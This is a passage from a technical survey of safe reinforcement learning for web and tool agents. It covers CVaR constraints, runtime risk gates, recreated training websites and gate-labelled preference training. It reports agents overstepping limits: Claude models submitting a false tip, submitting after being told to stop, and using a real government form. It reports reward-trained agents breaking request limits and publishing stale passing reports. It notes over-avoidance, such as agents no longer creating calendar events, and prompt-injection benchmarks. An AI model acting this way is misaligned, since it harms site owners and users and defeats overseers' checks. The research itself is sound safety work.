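Papers often use a shorter definition, the average of all losses at or above the cutoff. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, give the two definitions as equivalent for continuous losses. But most violation costs are exactly zero, and the shorter definition can fail badly in that case. In the example, the 95th percentile is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the shorter definition averages all 100 trajectories and gives 0.14.

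The choice of tail fraction matters too. These three made-up agents have the same mean loss:

| Losses in 100 attempts | Mean | Attempts with a loss | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lose 1, one loses 10 | 0.14 | 5% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 14 lose 1 | 0.14 | 14% | 1 | 1 |
| One loses 14 | 0.14 | 1% | 2.8 | 14 |

The average over the worst 5% of attempts is the same for the first and third agents but different for the second. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. When violations are rarer than the tail fraction, the tail contains all of them, and CVaR equals the mean divided by the tail fraction (here, 0.14/0.05 = 2.8). So for an agent that violates rules in 2% of attempts, limiting the average over the worst 5% to 2.8 is the same as setting an ordinary budget of 0.14 on the mean. A CVaR limit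 differs from an ordinary budget only if the tail fraction is smaller than the violation rate.

To train on CVaR, an algorithm can hold η fixed between occasional updates and subtract μ·max(0, C − η)/α from each attempt's reward, where μ is the weight on tail risk. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, the four small breaches receive no penalty and the disaster receives 180μ. A developer who also cares about small breaches would therefore need to keep an ordinary penalty or budget. In GRPO, standardizing the costs within each group can remove the severity information that CVaR relies on.

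### Why tail estimates are noisy

The estimate of 2.8 depends heavily on a single trajectory. If the true probability of the disaster is 1%, about 37% of batches of 100 contain no disaster, 37% contain one and 18% contain two. With the four small breaches unchanged, the estimated CVaR would be 0.8, 2.8 or 4.6. A multiplier that followed these estimates would rise and fall even if the agent's behavior stayed the same. One false alarm with a recorded loss of 10 would also raise the estimate from 2.8 to 4.6.

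Rarer disasters are even harder to constrain. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 99% of batches contain none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a disaster. At that rate, an agent would still cause about ten disasters in 100,000 tasks.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin use more of the data by fitting a curve to all losses above a lower threshold and extrapolating it to the extreme tail. In simulated financial hedging, policies trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the raw CVaR estimate. This makes sense for market losses, where moderate losses help predict large ones. It seems less promising for web agents, because how often an agent opens a forbidden report may be a poor predictor of how often it pays the wrong person.

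Bourigault and colleagues instead restart a process from chosen states and sample more from those whose outcomes most affect the tail. In CliffWalking, a small gridworld, this reduced the squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with running complete attempts with the same amount of simulation. Their method evaluates a fixed agent rather than training one, but a developer with a resettable copy of the customer application could do the same by repeatedly restarting just before the agent decides whether to press Delete.

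### CVaR in web-agent experiments

Ma and colleagues also included a CVaR term in their web-agent experiment, but their budgets limited requests, delay and failed operations, not rule violations. An unconfirmed deletion that worked the first time would therefore add one or two requests and no failed operations.

The CVaR term applies to a failure loss between 0 and 10, which combines the number of failed steps, their type and the cost of recovery. The paper's method section sets budgets of 12 requests, an average delay of 600 milliseconds and a failure cost of 3. Its experiments section has the same delay budget but allows 35 requests and a failure cost of 7.

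The joint objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] + \sum_{i=1}^{3}\lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}[C_i] - b_i\big) + \mu\,\mathrm{CVaR}(Z)$$

where the b_i are the budgets and Z is the failure loss. The signs are inconsistent. Maximizing J would encourage higher costs and worse failures, and minimizing it would discourage success. An earlier equation in the paper correctly subtracts the costs, so this may be only a typing error. However, the formula for updating the policy uses a risk score for each action instead of CVaR, which leaves it unclear what the agent actually optimized.

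| Setting | Requests per task | Page delay (ms) | Failure penalty factor | Completion | Cost per success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10–12 | 500–600 | 1.0–1.5 | 72.3% | 0.45 | 18.2% |
| Budgets only | 8–10 | 600–700 | 1.2–2.0 | 74.8% | 0.43 | 16.1% |
| Budgets and failure risk | 7–9 | 500–650 | 1.5–2.5 | 77.1% | 0.38 | 14.4% |
| CVaR | 6–8 | 550–650 | 2.0–3.5 | 80.5% | 0.32 | 12.5% |

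The CVaR version completed the most tasks and failed least often, but the failure penalty also rose from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR. The effect of the budgets is also unclear, because the unconstrained agent already met both versions of the request budget, and the agent with budgets exceeded the 600-millisecond delay limit that the unconstrained agent had met.

The table also omits the average loss in the worst attempts, which a CVaR term should reduce. The paper names no language model, and its policy network takes a list of numbers describing the page, past actions and tool delays. Overall, the paper provides weak evidence about tail constraints for web agents and none about unauthorized payments or deletions.

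*Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents Under Multi-Cost Budgets* (Dubois, Moreau and Lefèvre, 2026) addresses more relevant failures, including irreversible clicks, account deletions and payments. The paper describes 1,560 tasks from 62 website templates in an environment like WebArena, with no templates shared between training and test tasks. The comparison would be a good one because it sets the full method against ordinary PPO, PPO with budgets but no CVaR, and PPO with CVaR but no adaptive multipliers, each with five random seeds.

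The preprint reports that the full method completed more tasks and had fewer extreme failures, but it gives no success rates, violation rates or CVaR values, and it doesn't name the model. Its abstract only "recommends" such an evaluation, whereas the body describes one as complete. One of the two references it cites for its web benchmarks is a paper about credit card customers. Until the researchers publish numbers, the preprint is better read as a proposal than as evidence that the method works.

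### Training toward zero violations

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) train agents to satisfy a hard constraint of no violations. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of exactly 0 means violations have probability 0. It is hard to reach that point without falling into the inaction trap. Constrained Policy Optimization is prone to the trap because it ignores task reward whenever no small update meets the budget.

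In the deletion task, the agent has to open a record before it can ask about it or delete it. If it often deletes without asking, the quickest way to reduce violations may be to stop opening records. Wagner and colleagues prove that Constrained Policy Optimization gets stuck in this way in a small example with the same structure. Their own method demands only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in one small update:

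$$J_C(\text{new}) \le J_C(\text{old}) - \beta\,\big[J_C(\text{old}) - J_C(\text{lowest reachable})\big]$$

Suppose 10% of attempts contain a violation and the best single update would lower this to 6%. With β = 0.75, the new rate must be 7% or less. Among the updates that meet this limit, the algorithm looks for the one with the most task reward, so the agent can keep opening records while it learns to ask. In practice, the algorithm calculates one update for reward and one for safety, then blends them, using only as much of the safety update as needed to meet the limit.

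The researchers proved that the idealized version reaches the lowest possible cost and, for β below 1, the highest reward available at that cost. The proof assumes a finite problem and exact updates. They tested the practical version on simulated robots, with a budget of 0 for every competing method. "Safe reward" in this table counts any attempt with a violation as 0, much as Completion under Policy does:

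| Method | Car Circle, attempts without a violation | Car Circle, safe reward | Car Goal, attempts without a violation | Car Goal, safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 86% | 7.5 | 45% | 1.2 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.73 |

SB-TRPO had the best balance of safety and reward, but on the harder Car Goal task a third of its attempts still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and they recommend additional safeguards during use. Each run took 20 million steps with a very small neural network, so the results don't show whether the method is practical for language models in browsers.

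### Checking tail risk before an action

A safeguard during use can stop an action that training failed to eliminate. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, leave the model's weights unchanged and check each step as the agent works:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the system samples several possible outputs for it.
2. A rule program and a second scorer that reads the context assign a cost to each sample.
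3. The system averages the costliest samples, giving more weight to the worst. This is a variant of CVaR.
4. It compares the result with what remains of a budget for the whole attempt.

If the budget is 20 and earlier steps have used 12, the system allows an action with an estimated tail cost of 5 but rejects one with an estimated tail cost of 9. When it rejects an action, it returns to the state before that action and asks for another. After several rejections, such as three, it gives a safe fallback response and ends the attempt.

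Pan and colleagues tested this on tool-calling agents, not browser agents. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 on Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant malicious instructions:

| Version | Attacks through the user's prompt that succeeded | Attacks through tool outputs that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.8% | 63.2% | 92.0% |
| Full method | 48.4% | 42.3% | 94.8% |
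| Average cost instead of tail cost | 77.8% | 68.8% | 91.8% |
| No budget | 81.3% | 73.5% | 94.5% |

The tail measure worked much better than an average within this system. But the version with no budget did worse than the undefended agent, which suggests that another part of the system makes attacks easier. The gain of about 21 percentage points over no defense is therefore a better guide to the method's practical value than the larger gap in the ablation. Even with the full method, over 40% of the attacks succeeded. The results were better on AgentDojo, another tool-use benchmark, where the attack success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 6.8% to 1.4% and task completion hardly changed.

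Training can make an agent propose fewer dangerous actions, and it adds no computation when the agent is in use. An execution-time check needs extra samples and scoring at every step, and it doesn't teach the agent to ask for confirmation. It also has to run before an irreversible click, because returning the agent to an earlier state doesn't restore a deleted customer record.

For some severe actions, a developer can require confirmation or refusal instead of estimating the risk. In its 2025 system card for the browser agent o3 Operator, OpenAI says it aimed to have the model ask for confirmation before submitting a purchase or sending an email, and trained it to refuse banking transactions. These trained behaviors can still fail. A program that disables the Delete button until the log contains the user's agreement would block the click even if the model doesn't ask.

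## Training without committing violations on live websites

Disabling the Delete button protects customer records while an agent is in use, but it doesn't teach the agent to ask before deleting. An agent that learns from its own penalties must first take the penalized action. For example, it is penalized for an unconfirmed deletion only after it presses Delete without asking, and on a live website the record is gone before the detector flags the violation.

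These violations add up even when training works. Suppose an agent deletes a record without asking in 30% of its first 1,000 attempts, and training halves that rate in each later thousand. By the sixth thousand the rate is below 1%, but the agent has made about 590 unconfirmed deletions. A violation budget doesn't prevent this, because it constrains the final policy, not the total harm done during training. Real runs are longer, and a typical one on live websites by Yang and colleagues needed 43,200 calls to the judge model. At one call per attempt, a violation rate of 1% would mean about 430 violations on other people's websites.

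### Agents on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. None occurred during reinforcement learning, but an agent exploring a live site in training could do the same things.

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One page came from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip on July 18. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A rule program based on those instructions would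 therefore have recorded no violation. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28.

In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. A penalty could teach an agent that a particular button is final, but only after the agent has submitted the form.

A practice copy of a website doesn't prevent violations on the live site if the agent can still reach it. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased research model whose task was to fill out a practice version of a government form. Several times in one evaluation, the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, and the model then went to the real government website and submitted the real form.

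Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of them began with unclear or impossible tasks. The company is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage such workarounds. An outcome reward could easily encourage workarounds by accident. If the intended route through a website is broken, only attempts that succeed by another route receive a reward, and training reinforces whatever the model did in those attempts.

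Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behavior. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

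A similar check could make training with penalties safer, because the agent could receive a penalty for proposing a forbidden click that never reaches the website. But the check would stop only the violations it could recognize in advance. To prevent the mistaken form submissions, it would have to detect beforehand that no confirmation page would appear.

### Four places to train

The alternative is to train somewhere else. Each option changes what a developer can undo and what a detector can observe:

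| Training setting | What the developer can reset | Violations a detector can observe | What may fail to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live website | The browser session, but not the website's records | Those visible in the browser | Little at first, though websites change |
| Recreated website | The whole site, including its database | Any that leave a trace in the database or the action log | Rules of the original that the copy lacks |
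| Learned simulator | Any page from which a recording exists | Those visible in the actions or predicted pages | Habits based on wrong predictions |
| Verified synthetic website | The whole site, including its database | Any data change that breaks a coded rule | Reliance on the site to refuse bad changes |

Yang and colleagues trained their agent on live websites, where it must handle pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures. Their software retries failed page loads and separates website failures from the model's own. That makes the training signal cleaner, but it can't undo a change the agent makes to a record on someone else's server. Their reward covers only format and task success, so the agent wouldn't learn from committing a violation.

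In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 rebuild real websites from screenshots. Each copy includes working code, a database and scripts that reset everything. The coding agent clicks through the copy in a browser and repairs the bugs it finds. This takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per website on average. The system then generates tasks, each with a program that queries the database to check the result. External network access is off, which would have prevented the move from the practice form to the real one.

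Human raters found that 90% of the functions they tried on these copies worked and that 90% of tasks were possible, but the checking programs judged completion correctly only 76% of the time. Most of the checking errors arose because a reset filled the database with different random data. A safety detector would have the same problem if, for example, a reset removed the customer whose deletion the user had approved. The coding agent also failed to build 39 of 136 websites.

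The checking programs read the database through an interface that excludes payments, authentication and personal data. This is a sensible precaution, but a detector would need additional access to catch some of the violations that matter most, such as a payment to the wrong account.

Chae and colleagues trained only on successful attempts, without reinforcement learning or penalties. The skills transferred, with Qwen3-4B's success rate rising from 7.9% to 13.9% on a version of WebArena and from 13.2% to 20.5% on live websites. The researchers didn't measure violations, and safe habits may transfer less well than skills. Screenshots show a Delete button, but they may not show whether an "Are you sure?" prompt follows. An agent trained on a copy that always shows the prompt could learn to press Delete and wait for it, much as Haiku 4.5 waited for its confirmation page.

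### Simulated pages and rejected changes

A developer can train a model to predict how a website would respond, rather than build the website. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b to describe how an action changes a page. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent then practiced on the predicted pages. None of its actions reached a real server, and each attempt could start from any page in a set of recorded attempts, including one halfway through a task.

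The simulator matched the real change in 97% of cases when an action altered only part of a page. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and a judge model found 12% of the predictions for those actions completely wrong. If every mismatch counts as an error, roughly 6% of steps are wrong. If errors are also independent, about 27% of five-step attempts and 72% of 20-step attempts would contain at least one. Ding and colleagues capped simulated attempts at five steps and found that longer ones made the agent worse.

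Five steps are just enough for the confirmed deletion but too few for many violations whose consequences appear later. The simulator also has no database, so only the predicted page can show which record a click deleted. The researchers removed invalid actions from the simulator's training data, which may therefore contain few examples of what follows a mistake. The reward is based on a model's judgment of whether the agent finished the task and includes no signal for violations.

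The agent succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena tasks, up from 15.8% for the supervised agent it started from. However, that run replaced half of the simulated attempts with recordings of real expert attempts. Agents trained only on simulated attempts tended to do worse than the supervised agent, and the gains leveled off at about 40% real data. For safety training, the recordings would presumably have to include people following the rules, such as asking before they delete something.

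Of these training environments, only the one in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has something like a safety penalty. It consists of 500 synthetic websites for areas such as banking and healthcare. Each action that changes stored data has a marker that lists the conditions for the change and the database fields the action may change. For the deletion task, a marker could require a logged confirmation and allow changes only to that customer's record.

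When the agent triggers a marker, a generative model proposes the database change and a program validates it. The program checks the marker's conditions, the permitted fields, the database format and general rules such as access permissions. If the change fails any check, the website stays as it was and the agent loses γ. The full reward for step k is

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + \alpha\,(\Psi_{k+1} - \Psi_k) - \gamma\,\epsilon_k - \eta$$

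Here Ψ is the share of the task's intermediate conditions that the database and session satisfy, ε_k is 1 if the program rejected the change, and η is a small penalty per step. Because a rejection leaves the website intact, an agent can still ask for confirmation and finish the deletion in the same attempt.

The penalty has two weaknesses. The generative model might generate a bad change in response to a good click, and the agent would be penalized for the simulator's mistake. The validator also rejects only changes that break a coded rule, so deleting the wrong customer would pass if the agent had permission to delete customers and no marker required a confirmation for that record.

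Removing the validation lowered the agent's success rate from 58.7% to 48.1% and raised the share of updates that left the data in an invalid state from 2.8% to 14.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because without validation the simulator also accepts corrupt data. The agent was a network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a language model.

Building the websites carefully also matters because an agent rewarded for outcomes could learn to look for workarounds when a task is impossible. Only 48.6% of the generated tasks were possible before any repairs, compared with 94.8% afterward.

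These websites block forbidden changes and give the agent a small penalty for attempting them. The same click would go through on a real website without such a check, so the agent has to stop proposing these changes, not just recover well after a refusal.

### From a gate's verdicts to training data

A gate is a program that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that a policy forbids. Each blocked action is also a labeled example of a violation, and *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used these examples to train the agent that the gate guards. The experiments used the simulated banking, travel and office work ("workspace") settings of AgentDojo, a tool-calling benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads.

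Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each setting. A compiler from earlier work by Yu and others turned each policy into rules. In the compiler, a language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, a majority vote keeps the stable ones, and a program repairs or rejects defective ones. The resulting gate contains no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same trajectory.

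One banking rule forbids payments to a recipient the user never named and who isn't in the account history. To apply it, the gate rebuilds a record of the conversation before each call and keeps the user's words separate from text that tools returned. An instruction hidden in a bill therefore can't count as the user naming a recipient.

For each attempt, let u be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let v be the number of calls that the gate would deny. The reward is

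$$r(\tau) = u(\tau) - \lambda\,v(\tau)$$

This is the familiar penalized reward, but Yu never optimizes it. It only defines the labels for two stages of training:

1. The model attempts each training task several times with the gate off. A program replays the 2,351 attempts through the gate and keeps up to eight per task that have u = 1 and v = 0. The model learns to imitate these 158 compliant successes.
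2. For each pair, the program takes a compliant success as the chosen attempt and an attempt at the same task with v > 0 as the rejected one. It cuts the rejected attempt right after the turn with the first denied call. The model then trains on 113 such pairs with direct preference optimization.

In its standard form, the preference loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\Big]\Big)$$

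Here τ⁺ is the chosen attempt, τ⁻ is the rejected one, σ is the logistic function, and π_ref is the model after the first stage. The loss falls as the chosen attempt becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Yu set β to 0.1 and added a term that trains the model to keep imitating the chosen attempt.

The penalty weight λ doesn't appear in this loss. The chosen attempt has a reward of 1 and the rejected one has at most 1 − λ, so their order is the same for any positive λ. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose a weight, but the loss penalizes an attempt with five forbidden payments no more than an attempt with one. If the model never completes a task without a violation, that task provides no pairs.

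Cutting off the rejected attempt after the denied call keeps training from discouraging the agent's later steps. Training still discourages the harmless steps before the call to some extent, unlike an online penalty that applies only to the offending action.

The method doesn't by itself solve the exploration problem. The model carried out its violations during data collection, which was harmless only because AgentDojo is a simulation. But since training uses nothing after the denied call, a developer could leave the gate on while collecting attempts and still use each blocked call as a negative example. Violations that the gate missed would still go through.

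### Results on AgentDojo

Yu trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on user tasks kept out of training, with the gate off. The table also includes versions whose rejected attempts came from other sources. A violating attempt contains at least one call that the gate would deny. Writing tasks are those that require changing data.

| Training | Seeds | Violating attempts | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Writing tasks completed |
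|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Imitate all successes | 1 | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% | 18.7% |
| Imitate compliant successes | 3 | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% | 21.3% |
| Then reject violating attempts (full method) | 3 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% | 21.1% |
| Then reject any failures | 3 | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% |
| Then reject violation-free failures | 3 | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% | 20.6% |
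| Then reject successful attacks | 1 | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% | 19.0% |

The full method cut the share of attempts with violations from 37.2% to 10.3%, while overall task completion rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. The rise in completion came in the imitation stage, while about two-thirds of the drop in violations came in the preference stage. The runs with three different seeds all used the same attempts and preference pairs, so comparing them measures only how much the result depends on chance during fine-tuning.

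Checking successful training attempts for compliance had little effect on violations, probably because only 71 of the 570 contained one. The gate's verdicts were more useful for choosing what to reject.

### The collapse on travel tasks

On travel tasks that require writing data, completion fell from 64.3% (nine of 14 attempts) to 0% after training. The pooled rate barely moved because completion rose from 12.9% to 23.7% on workspace tasks that require writing data and stayed at 25% in banking. These breakdowns come from one seed, and the travel figure covers only two tasks, each with seven different planted instructions.

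Both tasks require a calendar event, and the trained model stopped creating calendar events. This resembles the inaction trap, but for a single tool. The model can satisfy its training pairs by learning "don't use the calendar" instead of "don't create events that the user didn't ask for." Yu argues that the training data must include both permitted and forbidden uses of each guarded tool. The collected attempts included 25 legitimate calendar events, but that wasn't enough here. Limiting the number of rejected examples per tool raised overall completion to 43.9% in one run, but the model still completed none of the travel writing tasks.

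The gate also makes mistakes. In one of the two travel tasks, the user asks the agent to "add an event," but "add" isn't among the 12 words that the gate recognizes as a request for a change, so it rejects an event that the user wanted. Similar errors in the training tasks account for 26 of the 71 successes that the gate marked as violations. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's attempts through the gate before training, to check that it doesn't reject anything the user requested. Yu ran this check but left the rules unchanged for training.

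Another test used 41 situations from the training tasks in which the model could make either a permitted or a forbidden call with the same tool. Training reduced forbidden calls from 56.1% to 0% and raised permitted ones from 19.5% to 24.4%. So the model learned to tell permitted recipients from forbidden ones, but only for payments and emails. It avoided hotel reservations and calendar events in every case. The test used one seed, and 13 of the 41 situations also occurred in the model's rejected training examples.

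The failure was worse on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where Yu used handwritten rules to label the pairs. After preference training, the model made no bookings, changes or cancellations in 60 conversations. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably because some require none of these actions, but it had completed 40% before preference training. This result also comes from a single run.

### Which attempts to reject and where to cut them

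The versions compared in the table use the same chosen attempts, starting model and training settings, but differ in which attempts they reject. The violation rate fell as the share of rejected attempts containing a violation rose. It was 31.9% when none contained one (violation-free failures), 20.2% when 55% did (any failures) and 10.3% when all did (the full method). This is good evidence that the gate's verdicts matter, not just preference training in general.

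Rejecting successful attacks stopped attacks as well as the full method did, but it left more than twice as many attempts with violations. Only 34 of the 63 rejected attempts contained a call that the gate would deny. The full method also did better than the version that rejected violation-free failures, and its larger number of pairs doesn't explain that advantage. When the full method was limited to 73 pairs, the same number as that version, its violation rate was 6.2% in one run.

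The evidence for cutting at the denied call is weaker. When Yu cut the same violating attempts at a random turn, the violation rate was 16.9% instead of 9.2%, with one seed each. On the 230 test cases that every version could process, the difference was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 17.3). Cutting the successful attacks at their first writing call made no clear difference (19.8% instead of 22.0%, also with one seed each), perhaps because that call wasn't always the forbidden one.

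### New rules, new attacks and the gate in use

To test whether compliance transfers, Yu trained the model only on banking and travel tasks and tested it on workspace tasks, which have their own four rules. The share of attempts that violated a rule fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for a model trained on all three settings. Workspace shares two types of check and two tools with travel, so its rules weren't entirely new. Most of the improvement came from the shared tools, but the share of attempts with a forbidden file deletion rose from 3.9% to 8.3%.

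Violations also fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under a style of attack the model hadn't seen in training. Both transfer results come from one seed. Yu also wrote the travel and workspace policies knowing the benchmark's attacks, so these tests are easier than an unfamiliar website would be.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar drop in violations, from 37.3% to 10.2%, but its task completion fell from 48.6% to 38.0%. These figures also come from a single run.

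Yu recommends keeping the gate on after training. With the gate on, training reduced the share of attempts in which it intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%, and no attacks succeeded against the trained model. The trained model completed 36.0% of tasks with the gate on and 40.0% with it off, while the untrained model completed 32.2% with the gate on. These figures come from one seed. Training makes the gate less disruptive, but the gate still has to check every call and still refuses some legitimate ones.

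A web agent would need a different gate. In AgentDojo, a payment is a single call that names the recipient and the amount. A web agent clicks "Send," so the gate would first have to identify the recipient from the page.

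## How much task success compliance costs

After Yu trained Qwen3-4B to avoid violations, the model completed fewer tasks. Such a drop can occur because the agent no longer completes tasks that it could complete only by breaking a rule, and an employer shouldn't want those successes back. It can also occur because the agent stops doing work that the rules allow, as Yu's larger model did when it stopped creating calendar events.

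### Separating the two losses

Three rates from the same attempts tell a developer more than the success rate alone. Let S be the share of attempts that succeed, V the share that contain a violation, and F the share that succeed without one. F is safe completion, the quantity that Completion under Policy measures. The share of attempts that succeed with a violation is then S − F. If the subscript 0 marks an agent trained without a penalty and 1 marks an agent trained with one, the lost success is

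$$S_0 - S_1 = \underbrace{\big[(S_0 - F_0) - (S_1 - F_1)\big]}_{\text{fewer successes with a violation}} + \underbrace{(F_0 - F_1)}_{\text{fewer safe completions}}$$

The rates also give the share of attempts that fail without any violation, which is 1 − F − V. Here are four made-up agents:

| Agent | Success | Violations | Safe completion | Success with a violation | Failure without a violation |
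|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 65% | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Learned to ask before deleting | 80% | 3% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Still skips the question, does less other work | 80% | 65% | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| Avoids deletions altogether | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The agent that learned to ask and the one that still skips the question both have success rates 10 points lower than the agent without a penalty. The agent that learned to ask is still much better than the agent without a penalty, because it has 58 points fewer successes with a violation and 48 points more safe completions. The agent that skips the question has 10 points fewer safe completions and just as many successes with a violation.

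The agent that avoids deletions is harder to assess. The successes that made up its 60-point drop had all involved violations, so by the formula it has lost no lawful work. But the agent that learned to ask shows that most of those tasks could have been done lawfully. The three rates can't show whether a rule-breaking success had a lawful alternative, so the developer needs tasks with a known lawful solution. A second version of each task in which the rule doesn't apply also helps, because an agent that still avoids the restricted action there is giving up permitted work.

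### The same job with and without permission

Shen built tasks of this kind as tool workflows, so the agent calls functions instead of clicking through web pages. In the API task, the agent has to finish a set of jobs using local computation and requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. Each task has two versions that differ only in the limit, with the same jobs, deadline, tools and scoring.

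Before accepting a task, Shen's software ran two solutions to it. These confirmed that an agent could reach the minimum goal within the limit, but could score higher than any compliant solution by breaking it.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO in two ways. One agent received only the task reward. The other lost 1 point if its history contained any violation, presumably more than any shortcut could gain. Each agent then made 48 attempts per version, two on each of 24 tasks. The work score depends on the value of the jobs the agent actually finished, and 1 means all of it:

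| Measure | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Restricted version* | | | |
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Violations that beat every compliant strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| *Fully authorized version* | | | |
| Work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Attempts that finished all the work | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

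All three agents reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so a plain success rate would be 100% for each and would not show the difference.

Under the restriction, the penalized agent did 0.219 less work than the unpenalized agent, which was trained on task reward alone. Most of that difference was probably unauthorized work, since in 70.8% of its attempts the unpenalized agent broke the limit and scored more than any compliant strategy could. With full authorization, the penalized agent did 0.034 less work, which is a real loss because all of that work was allowed. If it gave up the same amount of authorized work under the restriction, the other 0.185, or about 85% of the difference, came from unauthorized requests. This estimate is rough, because an agent working close to a limit might be more cautious than one with plenty of room.

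The penalized agent did better than the untrained model on every measure in the table. It also did more work when it had full authorization, which shows that it hadn't simply learned to avoid external requests. On one pair of tasks, it made 9 requests under the restriction and 17 with the higher limit. Its work score rose from 0.708 to 1, with no violation in either attempt.

Shen also tested agents on 24 new API tasks with four different allowances. These are the average work scores over two wordings of each limit:

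| Requests allowed | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Restricted | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Intermediate | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Expanded | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The penalized agent does more as its allowance rises, and at the highest allowance it does almost as much as the unpenalized one (0.981 against 0.987 before rounding). The penalty therefore reduced lawful work by a small amount, somewhere between 0.006 and 0.034 in these two tests. In 288 attempts across the three lower allowances, the unpenalized agent made 135 violations that beat every compliant strategy, and the penalized agent made one.

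A new form of the rule, which gave each account its own limit instead of one shared limit, was harder to follow. The penalized agent broke it in 15 of 96 attempts, still far fewer than the untrained model's 33 and the unpenalized agent's 78.

### When the lost score was never real work

In the API task, the extra output was real, even though the agent wasn't authorized to produce it. Shen's validation task, where the agent has to repair software and publish a test report, has a different shortcut: the agent can publish an old report that shows a pass. Training on the score alone pushed the score close to its maximum, but the actual repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208 when the agent had full authorization. With the rules in force, it fell to 0.072, and all 48 attempts contained a violation.

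The agent trained with the penalty committed no violations in 48 attempts and completed 0.808 of the work. Here the only successes lost to compliance were false ones, and the agent regained much, but not all, of the real work. With full authorization it reached 0.813, compared with 0.926 for the model before any training.

A web agent can get credit for a task it hasn't completed, for instance by marking a support ticket as resolved without fixing the problem. If the checker looks only at the ticket's status, a penalty that stops this will appear to reduce task success.

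### Shortcuts from a minority of tasks

The apparent loss of task success from compliance also depends on what the unpenalized agent has learned by the time of the comparison. Shen varied the share of training tasks in which breaking the limit beat every compliant strategy. After equal training, an agent that met this conflict in 25% of its tasks committed such violations in 18.8% of restricted API attempts, compared with 81.3% for an agent that met it in every task.

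Their restricted work scores were 0.740 and 0.945. A compliant agent with a score of 0.689 would seem to have lost 0.05 compared with the first and 0.26 compared with the second, even though its own behavior was the same in both comparisons.

Making conflicts a smaller share of training only delayed the violations. After 128 updates on the 25% mixture, the rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% on API tasks and 83.3% on a resource allocation task. Performance on fully authorized work was already 0.999 at the earlier comparison and ended at 1.000. The later training therefore produced almost no useful improvement that this test could detect, while violations went from occasional to very common. A developer who tracked only authorized performance would have missed the increase.

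### Adding the penalty late

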